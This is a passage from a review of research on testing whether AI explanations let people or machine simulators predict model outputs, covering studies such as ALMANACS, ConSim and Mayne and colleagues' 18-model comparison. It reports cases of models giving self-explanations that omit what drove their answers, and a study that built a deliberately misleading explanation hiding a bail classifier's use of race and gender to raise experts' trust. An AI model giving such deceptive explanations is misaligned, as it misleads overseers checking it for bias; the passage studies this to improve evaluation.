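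Recent guidance is stricter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has evaluators report the smallest effect they could detect, how they handled multiple comparisons and dependent data, and which analyses they planned in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that measure how access to AI affects people, but its statistical advice also suits simulation tests. It recommends reporting effect sizes with intervals and sets a significance threshold of .005 for new causal claims. In the worked example, that threshold would raise the required sample from 110 people per group to about 185.

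It is better to base a power calculation on the smallest gain that would justify using the explanation than on a standard "medium" effect. *Explanation Navigator* calculated that it needed 53 people per condition to detect a medium effect, which for two groups means a difference of half a standard deviation. In the worked example that would be nearly 7 points, so an experimenter who cared about a 5-point gain would recruit too few people.

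The experimenter can then preregister the plan, which means publishing it before collecting data. For a simulation test, the plan should name the main comparison, the number of people and items, the rules for excluding participants, and the analysis. Exclusion rules matter most in small experiments, where dropping one person can change the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses and used a small pilot to choose a sample large enough to detect, with 80% power, a $50,000 difference in how far people moved from the model's price.

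## Student models and language models as simulators

Detecting a 5-point gain can take more than 200 people, so comparing ten explanation methods on six datasets could take thousands. Many researchers therefore use a machine-learning model as the simulator. It costs little and can be given thousands of examples, whereas the students in Hase and Bansal's study saw 16. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers can't tune an explanation method automatically if every adjustment requires a new experiment with people.

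A machine has different knowledge and abilities from a person, which can change what the test measures. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) give the extreme case of an "explanation" that lists all the task model's weights, which would let a machine reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but would tell a person nothing. They therefore allow only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words, and use several simulators, some built differently from the task model. Even a readable explanation might help a machine but not a person, or the reverse.

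### Explanations during training only

Pruthi and colleagues compare an explanation to help from a teacher. Someone applying to graduate school might try to predict an admissions committee's decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gave informative explanations for its past decisions, the applicant should predict better.

In the machine version of the test, a student model learns to imitate the task model. One copy of the student trains on the task model's inputs and outputs, and another also gets explanations. Both copies then predict the task model's outputs on new inputs, without explanations. The simulatability gain is the accuracy of the copy trained with explanations minus the accuracy of the other.

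As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, explanations can't leak the test answers, because the student already has the output for every explained example and the test items come without explanations. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues included a trivial explanation that marks the first tenth of a review's words if the output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. A simulator that saw these marks during the test could tell every output from them.

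The students used the highlighted words in one of two ways. In attention regularization, training penalises the student when its attention weights differ from the highlights. These weights set how much each word counts when the network combines information from different words. In multitask learning, the student predicts both the output and which words are highlighted.

The task model was a BERT classifier that labelled 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each explanation method highlighted the 10% of words it scored highest. The table shows how often three student models predicted the classifier's output. The first two used attention regularization, and the third used multitask learning. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

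| Highlighted words | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student with attention, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student without attention, 4,000 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Plain gradients | 91.6% | 79.0% | 77.3% |
| Gradient times input | 91.7% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
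| DeepLIFT (compares the input with a blank one) | 92.0% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| Layer conductance (traces effects through one layer) | 92.3% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 81.1% | 78.1% |

Across all the students, the task model's attention weights helped most, followed by integrated gradients, while LIME and plain gradients helped least. Attention regularization might favour attention weights, since it trains the student to copy them, but they were also among the best highlights for the student with no attention mechanism. The rankings agreed only partly across students and ways of learning, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

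The trivial marks lowered the accuracy of the first two students by about 9 and 10 points, as we would hope. They raised the third student's accuracy by 6 points, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that such marks don't beat having no explanation, and highlighting random words raised it by almost 5. Neither gain was statistically significant, but having to predict any highlights may have helped this student learn. Attention weights beat no highlights by 7 points but random highlights by only about 2, so random highlights seem to be the fairer baseline.

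The gain also depends on how many examples the student has trained on. In a separate experiment, people supplied both the labels and the highlights for film reviews. Their highlights raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews, but only from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. When the explanations came from a question-answering model, a gain of 7.9 F1 points with 250 examples disappeared with 16,000. The test therefore measures how much faster a student learns with explanations, and a student with enough examples may not need them.

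Some later researchers gave the student explanations during the test as well as in training, as Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) did in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, on tasks where the task model compares two texts. Pairs of phrases helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 F1 points. Leakage might account for some of the gain. Sun and colleagues argue that highlights can't leak the output because they add no information to the input, but Pruthi and colleagues' trivial marks show that the choice of words can encode the output.

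### Prompting a language model

A large language model can act as the simulator without training on the task model's outputs, because an experimenter can put examples and explanations in a prompt and ask for a prediction. To test explanations this way, Mills and colleagues built ALMANACS, a set of yes-or-no questions on twelve topics related to AI safety, such as power seeking, sycophancy and hiring decisions. The questions have no objectively right answers, so the simulator can't predict the output by working out the truth. Each question comes from a template with five gaps, and some of the phrases that fill the gaps appear only in the test questions.

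The task models were two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the simulator was GPT-4. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, with the task model's probability of answering "yes" to each. In most conditions it also saw an explanation of each answer. It then predicted the probability of "yes" for the test question, without seeing an explanation of that answer. If the true probability is *y* and the prediction is *ŷ*, the error is

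*y*·log(*y*/*ŷ*) + (1 − *y*)·log((1 − *y*)/(1 − *ŷ*))

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. With natural logarithms, predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% gives an error of about 0.09.

| What GPT-4 saw | Average error, 3-billion model | Average error, 7-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten examples only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Plus a similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
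| Plus the task model's rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plus the words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Plus the top words by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the four explanation methods reliably improved on the examples alone. A logistic regression fitted to the training questions, without any explanations, had errors of 0.11 and 0.09, almost as low as GPT-4's.

Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could use an explanation at all. They made an artificial task model that scores the phrase in each gap and adds up the weighted scores, and they wrote explanations of it by hand. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague description and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, which suggests that explanations from the four methods added little to the examples. However, the handwritten explanations described the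 artificial model's behavior across a whole template, while the others mostly concerned single answers, and GPT-4 may have been worse at generalising from those.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to concept-based explanations of text classifiers. GPT-4o-mini first read a description of the task, sometimes with a list of concepts that counted for or against each class. In most versions it then saw examples of the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts that came without explanations. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings for about $7, less than *Explain, Edit, and Understand* paid a single participant.

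The five methods for finding concepts put different constraints on the patterns they find in the classifier. Non-negative matrix factorization, which can add patterns together but never subtract them, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders, which use only a few patterns for each text, tied for second with independent component analysis. The other two, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below providing no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings.

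But the explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers hid the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". When GPT-4o-mini could see the real names, it did about as well without explanations. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts.

### Solving the task instead

Poché and colleagues followed up on this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They largely reproduced the ranking from *ConSim*, then added LIME and rationales and used four language models as simulators. When the simulators could see the real class names, concepts raised the accuracy of three of them, generally by only one to three points. Rationales didn't reliably help any of the four, and LIME significantly helped only one. Most types of explanation significantly lowered the accuracy of the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B.

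One baseline prompt described the task and listed the class names, but included no examples, outputs or explanations. Simulators given this prompt still scored above 70% on several datasets, although the researchers had chosen the items so that the task model was wrong on half of them. Even a simulator that matches every correct output must also match at least 40% of the task model's errors to reach 70% on such a test, so the simulators and the task models must have shared many mistakes.

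Adding information to the prompt changed few of the predictions. On average, simulators made the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time under any two versions of the prompt, including the one with only class names. On one set of film reviews, simulators that saw only class names gave the true label more than 90% of the time, but under every prompt, simulators matched the task model's output only 45% to 53% of the time. They were judging the reviews, and no explanation led them to predict the task model's errors.

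The content of the concepts seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave the "D.D.S." and "teeth" concept as evidence for "dentist", while another gave only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words like "Ph.D." and "Professor". Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling one simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally made its predictions worse.

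Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators relied mainly on what they already knew about the task. They don't claim that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may also have contained little useful information. The clearest gains came on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task is harder to solve directly.

Hiding the class names blocks this shortcut but creates another. A simulator that reads about someone who fills teeth still recognises a dentist, but it has to work out which label stands for "dentist". Poché and colleagues therefore tested a baseline in which the only concept for each class is the class's name. With real class names, this baseline did about as well as no explanation. With hidden names, it beat no explanation by 13.8 points and the best real method, sparse autoencoders, by 2.2 points. The baseline contains no information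 about how the classifier works, but once the simulator knows what the labels mean, it can again classify the texts itself.

Withholding explanations during the test doesn't prevent this, because a label means the same thing in every item. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough either, since the word "teeth" identifies a dentist almost as well as the name does. The ranking in *ConSim*, where explanations helped only when class names were hidden, may therefore partly reflect how clearly each method's concepts identified the classes.

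Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- include extra items that the task model gets wrong;
- include a baseline that only leaks the labels, to check that real explanations beat it;
- use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report the results for each;
- repeat the experiment with enough random samples, and report effect sizes as well as significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

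Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the best current models. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it could also solve more tasks without one, which makes the last recommendation more important.

### Comparing machine simulators with people

Simulators can give the same answers without responding to explanations in the same way. Three of Poché and colleagues' simulators agreed on about 85% of their predictions, most of which the explanations hadn't changed. To find out whether a machine can stand in for people, an experimenter has to compare how explanations affect the machine with how they affect people.

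Hase and colleagues compared human simulators with T5, the simulator they used for LAS, their leakage-adjusted score. Three of them took T5's place on 600 items. For each item, one person saw the input, another saw the explanation and the third saw both. The rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked the output, but only 0.29 for whether it helped the simulator predict the output, hurt or made no difference.

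| Effect on T5 | Hurt people | No difference to people | Helped people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurt | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No difference | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped | 5 | 104 | 50 |

Fewer than a third of the explanations that helped T5 also helped people, often because people could already predict the output from the input alone. People were also not misled by many of the explanations that misled T5. T5 missed many leaks as well. People could recover the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classified as non-leaking. Explanations classified as non-leaking determine half of the LAS score.

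The study's design may partly explain the low correlation. Different people made the predictions with and without the explanation, so some of the apparent effects are differences between people. T5 had also trained on the task models' outputs, while the researchers had no practice. Still, the results give little reason to rely on T5 to evaluate a single explanation.

Chen and colleagues compared people's and language models' judgments about what answer, if any, an explanation implies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.504 between people, 0.486 between people and GPT-4, and 0.339 between people and GPT-3. On the task about which of two replies people prefer, the figures were 0.265, 0.296 and 0.058, in the same order. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed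 with each other, but people disagreed so much on the second task that matching them is a low standard.

Mills and colleagues had ten people make predictions for 1,848 of the ALMANACS prompts. Across all the questions, no explanation method clearly helped either people or GPT-4. But on hiring decisions, rationales and highlighted words helped people and not GPT-4. GPT-4 was also more accurate than people on almost every topic compared, with or without explanations. It may have learned from the ten examples things that people noticed only with an explanation. For this reason, Mills and colleagues think their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to show a false one.

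A simulator may also favor explanations that don't help people. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowd workers 40 film reviews with highlights, then had them predict the classifier's output on 20 new reviews, half of which it had misclassified. Workers were right 75% of the time after seeing random highlights, 69% after attention weights, and 68% after LIME, although attention weights had helped machine students most. None of the differences was significant, and the groups were too small to show whether the machine ranking holds for people. Sun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that automated scores correlate strongly with human studies, but this experiment doesn't support that claim.

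Gains can also differ greatly between machines and people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker machine simulator and 15 for a stronger one, but by at most 6 for people on any type of edit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had to guess, while the machines could decline to answer and get no credit. On questions with added context, the weaker simulator scored only 40.5% without explanations, worse than guessing "yes" or "no" at random. Much of its gain probably came from answering more often.

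### What a machine simulator can replace

A machine simulator is most useful for screening. It can test hundreds of variants of an explanation method, detect some kinds of leakage and show whether an explanation contains information that a capable reader could use. Mills and colleagues' artificial task model is a good example of the last use, because GPT-4 could hardly have improved so much with uninformative explanations. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be useless or the simulator may have solved the task itself or learned enough from the examples.

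A machine can't show how much an explanation will help people, or whether they will read it, remember it and interpret it correctly. Rawshan and colleagues' participants found it difficult to remember a decision tree once it was hidden, but a language model with everything in its prompt doesn't have to remember the tree. *ConSim* acknowledges having no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order as language models do.

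A researcher could use student models or language models to narrow a long list of explanation methods to two or three, then test those with people. The human experiment should also include a method that the models ranked low. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the ranking excluded a method that people would have found helpful.

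## What language models' own explanations let observers predict

Chen and colleagues were the first to run the counterfactual test on language models' prose explanations of their own answers. Their 2023 study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but later researchers have built on its two scores, precision and generality.

A model might explain that eagles can fly because all birds can, and then be asked whether penguins, ostriches, sparrows, robins and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the four birds and nothing for bats, so the bat question is not counted. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and robins and "no" for penguins and ostriches, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, even though all four answers are correct. If it had wrongly answered "yes" for penguins and ostriches too, it would have scored 100%, because precision measures only whether a model's answers fit its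 explanation.

Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that remain. One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures ignores common words such as "can" and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one word ("fly") out of three ("penguins", "sparrows" and "fly"). Every other pair of bird questions also has a similarity of 1/3, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

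The models answered general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA and judged which of two replies to a post people would prefer. Crowd workers inferred the models' answers to the new general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4 inferred their judgments in the preference task. The table gives precision when the models reasoned before answering and when they justified their answers afterwards.

| Task | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
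| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise on both tasks. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning before the answer to be more precise, because the answer then depends on it, but the order made little difference. Averaged over the two models, precision was about 1 point higher on general knowledge when the model justified its answer afterwards, and about 1 point higher on preferred replies when it reasoned first. (The paper's text swaps the two tasks.) To check the score, they also made a model justify the answer it had rejected, which lowered precision from 83.4% to 38.2%.

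Chen and colleagues consider 80% low for questions with two possible answers. But they didn't measure how well people predict without an explanation, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed. Someone who knows only that a model said eagles can fly would probably expect it to say the same about sparrows. The explanations also didn't settle the answers to about 41% of the general-knowledge questions. If readers had guessed at random on these, they would have been right about 67% of the time overall.

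### Eighteen newer models

An older test of explanations plants a cue in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Recent models seldom follow such cues, so the test now has little to detect. In an online summary of their 2026 paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a new test. Their test has observers predict a model's answers to ordinary related questions and doesn't depend on the model following planted cues.

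Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, and the model predicts, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chooses whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Five language models acted as simulators and predicted each answer with and without the explanation.

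On average, explanations from each of the 18 models raised the simulators' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. The NSG, which is the share of the largest possible gain that was achieved, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All five wrong |
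| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
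| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Simulators could not have scored this well just by working out the true answers, because the models' average accuracy was only 39% to 67% on the six datasets that have true answers.

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. NSG rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models, but in the Gemma 3 family the 4-billion-parameter model had the highest NSG (36.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%) also scored higher than the larger Opus.

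The dataset mattered at least as much. Average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions much worse (−30.4%). On a separate set of questions about social bias, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Models may be worse at explaining moral and social judgments, but two datasets are too few to establish this. Mayne and colleagues also had to construct the edited questions differently for these two datasets.

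Frontier models' explanations tended to help simulators more when the models' stated confidence was higher. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised simulators' accuracy by 16.8 points when its stated confidence was high and by 8.9 points when it was medium. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were 13.3 and 4.7 points. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

### When every simulator was wrong

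Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators are wrong after reading it. The term is a little too strong, because the simulators might also have been wrong without it, or the model might have changed its answer by chance. Some individual cases are still troubling.

In one Moral Machines question, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that both options would kill four people and that a car should not deliberately turn towards pedestrians. A second question swapped the sexes. The explanation implies that GPT-5.2 would choose the barrier again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

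Neither explanation mentioned sex, yet both models spared the women each time. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could have contributed, though that is less likely when two models switch in the same direction.

Mayne and colleagues' wider analysis suggests that hidden social bias doesn't explain most of the failures, though it looks like the cause of this one. When models predicted incomes, highly misleading explanations were no more common if the new question changed a person's race, sex or age, but were about 40% or 60% more common (the paper gives both figures) if it changed the person's education. For breast cancer, they were 83% more common if the question changed radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

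But averages can hide exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. Its explanation for the first woman had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since race and marital status changed together, we can't tell which one affected the prediction.

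### People became more confident than accurate

Mayne and colleagues used only machine simulators. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to edited StrategyQA questions, first without explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

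With 700 questions in each round, the improvement comes to about 14 more correct predictions. If the predictions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +7 points, so explanations may not have helped people at all. Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and machines, which is too strong a conclusion for people. The rise in confidence is more worrying, since someone who feels much surer but is barely more accurate may rely on a model when they shouldn't.

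Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and was less useful when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. One participant, for example, read that something was possible "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say once a condition had changed. Explanations could also be persuasive but irrelevant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

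The two machine simulators gained far more, but the types of question with the largest gains differed between them. The weaker machine usually gained most when the edit substituted a term, such as "a sports car" for "a car". For the stronger one, changes of quantity, such as "some birds" for "all birds", produced some of the largest gains. When the edit added context, explanations helped the stronger machine much less than the weaker one, because the stronger machine could already predict 62.7% of those answers without explanations. For people, the differences between types of question are small enough to be due to chance, but the machine results show how much the choice of questions can affect an explanation's score.

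### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody could predict a whole summary word for word, as they might a yes-or-no answer, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) redefines a correct prediction. A language model splits the explanation into small units, such as "the key event" and "quotations". A new article is suitable for the test if it contains all of these units. Precision is the share of them that appear in the task model's summary of the new article. If an explanation mentions the key event, quotations and statistics, and the new summary leaves out the quotations, precision is 2/3.

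For medical advice, the explanation contains suggested actions and details about the patient, such as frequent sneezing for over three months. A new patient's question is suitable if it includes all of those details. Precision is the share of the suggested actions that appear in the advice given to the new patient.

Students checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in this way. For summaries, precision was 81% when the explanation came before the summary and 89% when it came after. For medical advice, the figures were 51% and 59%. A larger comparison of three models used GPT-4 Turbo as the checker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 93% on summaries, but no model scored above 66% on medical advice.

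Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain their use of skills, such as summarising, better than they explain answers that depend on stored knowledge. Some of the difference may come from the test. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations into units correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. A new patient can also have details that should change the advice. In one of the paper's examples, someone with chest pain during exercise has also started taking a high-caffeine supplement, so the advice should change to stopping the supplement. The score would count this change as a failure of the original explanation.

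The high precision on summaries is hard to interpret without a baseline. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so a reader could predict that much without an explanation. The students also checked which units appeared instead of making their own predictions, and the scoring rule treated all the units as ones a reader would have expected.

### Reasoning, quoted sentences and single words

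*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares several kinds of explanation on the same 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers. The explanations included the models' own rationales and feature attributions put into words. To produce the attributions, a program altered the passage to find the sentences or words that most affected an answer, then inserted them into a fixed template. The table shows the gain in exact matches, in percentage points.

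| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

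Single words barely helped GPT-5 mini, presumably because they lacked context. Having GPT-4o mini turn the attributions into smoother prose also helped little, and far less than quoting a sentence from the passage.

In one case, GPT-5 mini first predicted that a model would date the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. In another case, the reasoning led it to replace a correct name with "no answer". Much of the useful information in the reasoning seems to concern the passage rather than the particular model, since Llama's reasoning also raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in predicting the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

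Reasoning before the answer had a large advantage here, although neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's earlier study found a clear difference between the two orders. The difference in tasks may explain the discrepancy. A short justification of a yes-or-no answer can contain the whole argument, whereas a short reason for one answer about a passage may leave out most of what matters for the next question. But more reasoning isn't always better. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for users helped simulators more than the models' private reasoning, which was over five times as long.

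### Why the results differ

Explanations can correct only the mistakes a simulator would make without them, which vary by simulator. On questions where a model kept its answer, Mayne and colleagues' simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. The three weaker simulators, which made this mistake most often, gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while the two stronger ones gained about 5. The stronger simulators had less room to improve, but this only partly explains their smaller gains, because their NSG was also lower, at about 23% compared with 33% to 36%.

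Hong and Roth's machine simulators tended to make the opposite mistake of repeating GPT-4's original answer. Explanations generally made them do this less, with the largest drops, of 20 to 30 points, on questions written by language models where GPT-4's original answer had been wrong. Many of the human participants assumed that GPT-4 would answer consistently, which often worked when the new question was nearly a paraphrase of the original. People who assume this already avoid the mistake that explanations corrected most often for Mayne and colleagues' simulators, which may be one reason the participants gained so little from explanations.

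The rules for answering also affect the results. On the questions written by language models, Hong and Roth's participants were right only 53% of the time with explanations, while Chen and colleagues reported a precision above 80% for GPT-4 on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues wrote their questions to follow from the explanation, excluded those it didn't settle, and used annotators who had passed an exam. Hong and Roth's participants had to answer every question, including those that an explanation could hardly help with.

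The source of an explanation also matters. Poché and colleagues found that rationales written by a separate language model, Qwen3.5-2B, barely helped simulators predict text classifiers' outputs. We can't infer from this result whether a model's explanations of its own answers are useful.

The newest evidence, from Karvonen and colleagues in August 2026, gives some reason to doubt that the gains extend to open-ended conversations. In one of their cases, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Simulators had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behavior. The main experiment tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, not explanations written by the model, and none improved the predictions.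 But Karvonen and colleagues also found many cases, in models that reason before answering, where the visible reasoning did not make the cause easy to predict.

A model's behavior in conversations is probably harder to explain than its predictions from tables. Each record in Mayne and colleagues' tables has 8 to 13 features, so an explanation can discuss most of them. In a conversation, almost any phrase could have caused the behavior, and the model may not be able to identify which one did.

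## How simulatability relates to faithfulness and plausibility

Language models' explanations of their own answers helped machine simulators predict the models' answers to related questions. Mayne and colleagues treat this gain as a measure of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind an answer. Their argument can be split into four steps:

1. A faithful explanation reveals the criteria the model used.
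2. The model applies the same criteria to related inputs.
3. An observer who learns the criteria should therefore predict the model's outputs on those inputs more accurately.
4. So if explanations improve prediction, that is evidence that they are faithful.

The conclusion in step 4 reverses the direction of the argument. Even if every faithful explanation improved prediction, some unfaithful ones might too.

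### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation can contain a model's criteria without revealing them. Chen and colleagues give the example of the model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful because they are the model, but useless to a person trying to predict its output.

Even if people understand an explanation of one answer, it may not apply to the next question. Here the argument relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this assumption fails for language models, because even removing a comma can change the output. GPT-5.2 said it would not actively steer a car into pedestrians, then did so once the sexes were swapped. It may still have followed that principle the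 first time. This seems unlikely, but a test that records only answers can't rule it out.

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompt mattered. On three datasets, they gave Qwen3-32B different roles, such as diagnosis assistant, physician or cardiologist. Its NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%, with no significant differences. The average seems stable, although individual answers may still have changed.

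An explanation may also add little because the observer already knows the criteria. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's behavior agree with the rules it states. After training that changed the behavior, a predictor that never saw the rules was right 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. The stated rules were vague, and the model seems to have moved towards the behavior people would expect from any well-behaved assistant. This left less for an explanation to add, so the NSG was low even though the training was meant to bring the behavior closer to the rules. A low gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

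### Unfaithful explanations that do help

Bayes' rule shows how much a gain should change our minds:

odds of faithfulness after seeing a gain = odds before × P(gain | faithful) / P(gain | unfaithful)

If unfaithful explanations produce the same gain in simulatability as often as faithful ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gain is not evidence of faithfulness. So we need to know how easily an unfaithful explanation can improve simulatability.

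Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would learn when to trust the model. They could also use the map to predict its errors. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

A more realistic problem is an explanation that cites the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail-decision classifier that used race and gender. They generated an explanation that left out both features and cited acceptable ones, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Legal and criminal-justice experts who saw this explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that such an explanation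 can match the classifier's output on all the data when the acceptable features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones.

Suppose a classifier decides by race, its explanation cites jail terms, and the two features imply the same decision for 95% of defendants. A reader who believes the explanation will predict 95% of the outputs correctly. If an experimenter changes only the race in each record, every output will flip but the reader's predictions won't, so 95% of those predictions will be wrong.

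Whether a simulation test catches a false explanation of this kind therefore depends on the test inputs. Mayne and colleagues took their inputs from real records to avoid impossible combinations of facts, but real records also tend to preserve the correlations that make a false explanation look accurate. Artificial edits can break those correlations, so an experimenter testing faithfulness probably needs some edited inputs, even if they are less natural. The false explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs on similar records, but it should matter to anyone checking the classifier for discrimination.

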